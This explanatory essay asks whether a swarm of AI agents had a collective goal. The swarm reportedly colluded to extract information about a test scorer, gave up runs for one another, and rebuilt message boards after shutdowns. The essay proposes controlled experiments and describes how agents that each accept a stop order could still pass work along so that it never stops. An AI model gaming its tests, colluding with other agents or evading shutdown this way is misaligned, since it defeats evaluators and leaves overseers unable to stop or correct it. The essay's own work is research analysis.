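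The sacrifices are weaker evidence of a group goal than they seem, because several of the volunteers METR describes thought they had little or no chance of passing. Suppose an agent puts its own chance at 1% and thinks its report will raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes to gain 2 for the others, so even a slight disposition to help would be enough to make it volunteer. A volunteer that expected to pass would be much better evidence. The agent that cancelled its report did expect to pass, though it also doubted that the report would help much.

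But shared training doesn't rule out a collective goal. Natural selection gave scout bees their dispositions, yet a swarm can still correct errors that no scout detects. Anderson also points out that the two explanations overlap, because contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse while the swarm itself acted as a less aligned agent.

The second reading fits the present evidence better, because nearly all the agents had reasons connected with their own exercises, and their training helps explain why they cooperated. The Substack post *AI: the swarm is here* takes a position between the two readings. It says the agents showed "collective cognition" by pooling memory and work, but that this required no central mind and the agents never adopted a goal opposed to the one people had given them.

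### Tests for a group goal

A group with a goal should make up for lost members. Suppose five agents each do one step of a five-step project. If one agent drops out, the others could leave its step undone, or they could reassign it and finish late.

A small example of this occurred in July, when a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was unresponsive. A teammate checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and then restored the file.

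By contrast, activity fell sharply after a larger loss early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven agents classified as the attack's most important coordinators. The next day, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining work. This wasn't a clean test, because many ordinary members stopped too and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Researchers could run a better test in a sealed environment by removing only the coordinators from one group and the same number of ordinary members from another. If the first group filled the vacant roles and returned to the same project, that would be good evidence of a group goal.

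A group goal should also outlast the agents that began it. OpenAI's agents had been using an earlier message board since May. The company took the system hosting it offline on 5 July, and on 8 July agents built a new board in a different form. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes these episodes as successive "civilizations". But OpenAI says the agents that built the new board had been trained while the old one existed, so they may have kept the habit.

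The agents may also have reinvented the board. METR found that the agent that started the main board in July did not know about another board created about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Similar agents facing similar problems may keep finding the same solutions, just as traffic jams re-form.

To separate these explanations, researchers could gradually replace a group's members with agents that have easy exercises and no use for information about the scorer. A control group of similar agents would start with an empty message board. If only the first group pursued the old project, the aim would have survived through the group. Even if the newcomers were just obeying old messages, as a critic might say, the aim would no longer serve any member's own exercises, which is close to what the scale-free view means by a goal of the whole.

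The clearest sign that a collective had its own goals would be that it pursued something no member would pursue alone. The agents in July wanted passing scores, which each of them wanted anyway. METR thinks they achieved things together that even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone, but this shows greater ability rather than a new goal. Wanting to help the others isn't enough either, since an agent working alone has nobody to help. A fairer comparison would be to give one agent the same exercise, information and total computing budget as the group, and see whether it adopted the same aims.

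Groups can behave differently from their members. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues' finding that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone. Flint's populations sometimes reversed their members' preferences between words. Neither result shows that the group had a goal. Anderson expects swarms to develop more ambitious aims over time, because agents with ambitious aims have more reason to seek help, but says that the swarm in July pursued only the modest aim of getting answers to its tests.

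### What each view implies for safety

If the scale-free view is right, developers could align every member and still not know what goals the collective would pursue. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* warns that simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be *corrigible* (accept human correction) while the group is not. Suppose each of ten agents stops when told to, but first passes its unfinished work to another agent. An overseer who stops them one at a time will never stop the work. Developers would therefore have to test groups as well as single agents, and check whether a stop order ends the project everywhere.

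If the critics are right, talking about what the swarm wanted may distract people from the causes they can change. OpenAI gave agents impossible exercises, trained them to persist and collaborate, and let them use a shared system where they could leave messages. Newport holds the company responsible for running such agents unsupervised for long periods. Even *AI: the swarm is here*, which attributes cognition to the group, warns against letting responsibility get lost among the group's parts.

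One reader replied to Newport that talking about goals is useful because it helps us make predictions. For instance, if the agents hadn't believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers, they probably wouldn't have done much of what they did. That prediction is reasonable, but we can make it using only the beliefs and goals of the individual agents.

OpenAI could test the critics' explanation by giving the same model only solvable exercises, again with a place to leave messages. If the agents no longer gave up their runs for one another, impossible exercises would explain much of what looked like devotion to the group. If agents with a good chance of passing still gave up their runs to keep a joint project going, their behaviour would be much harder to explain by their own incentives.
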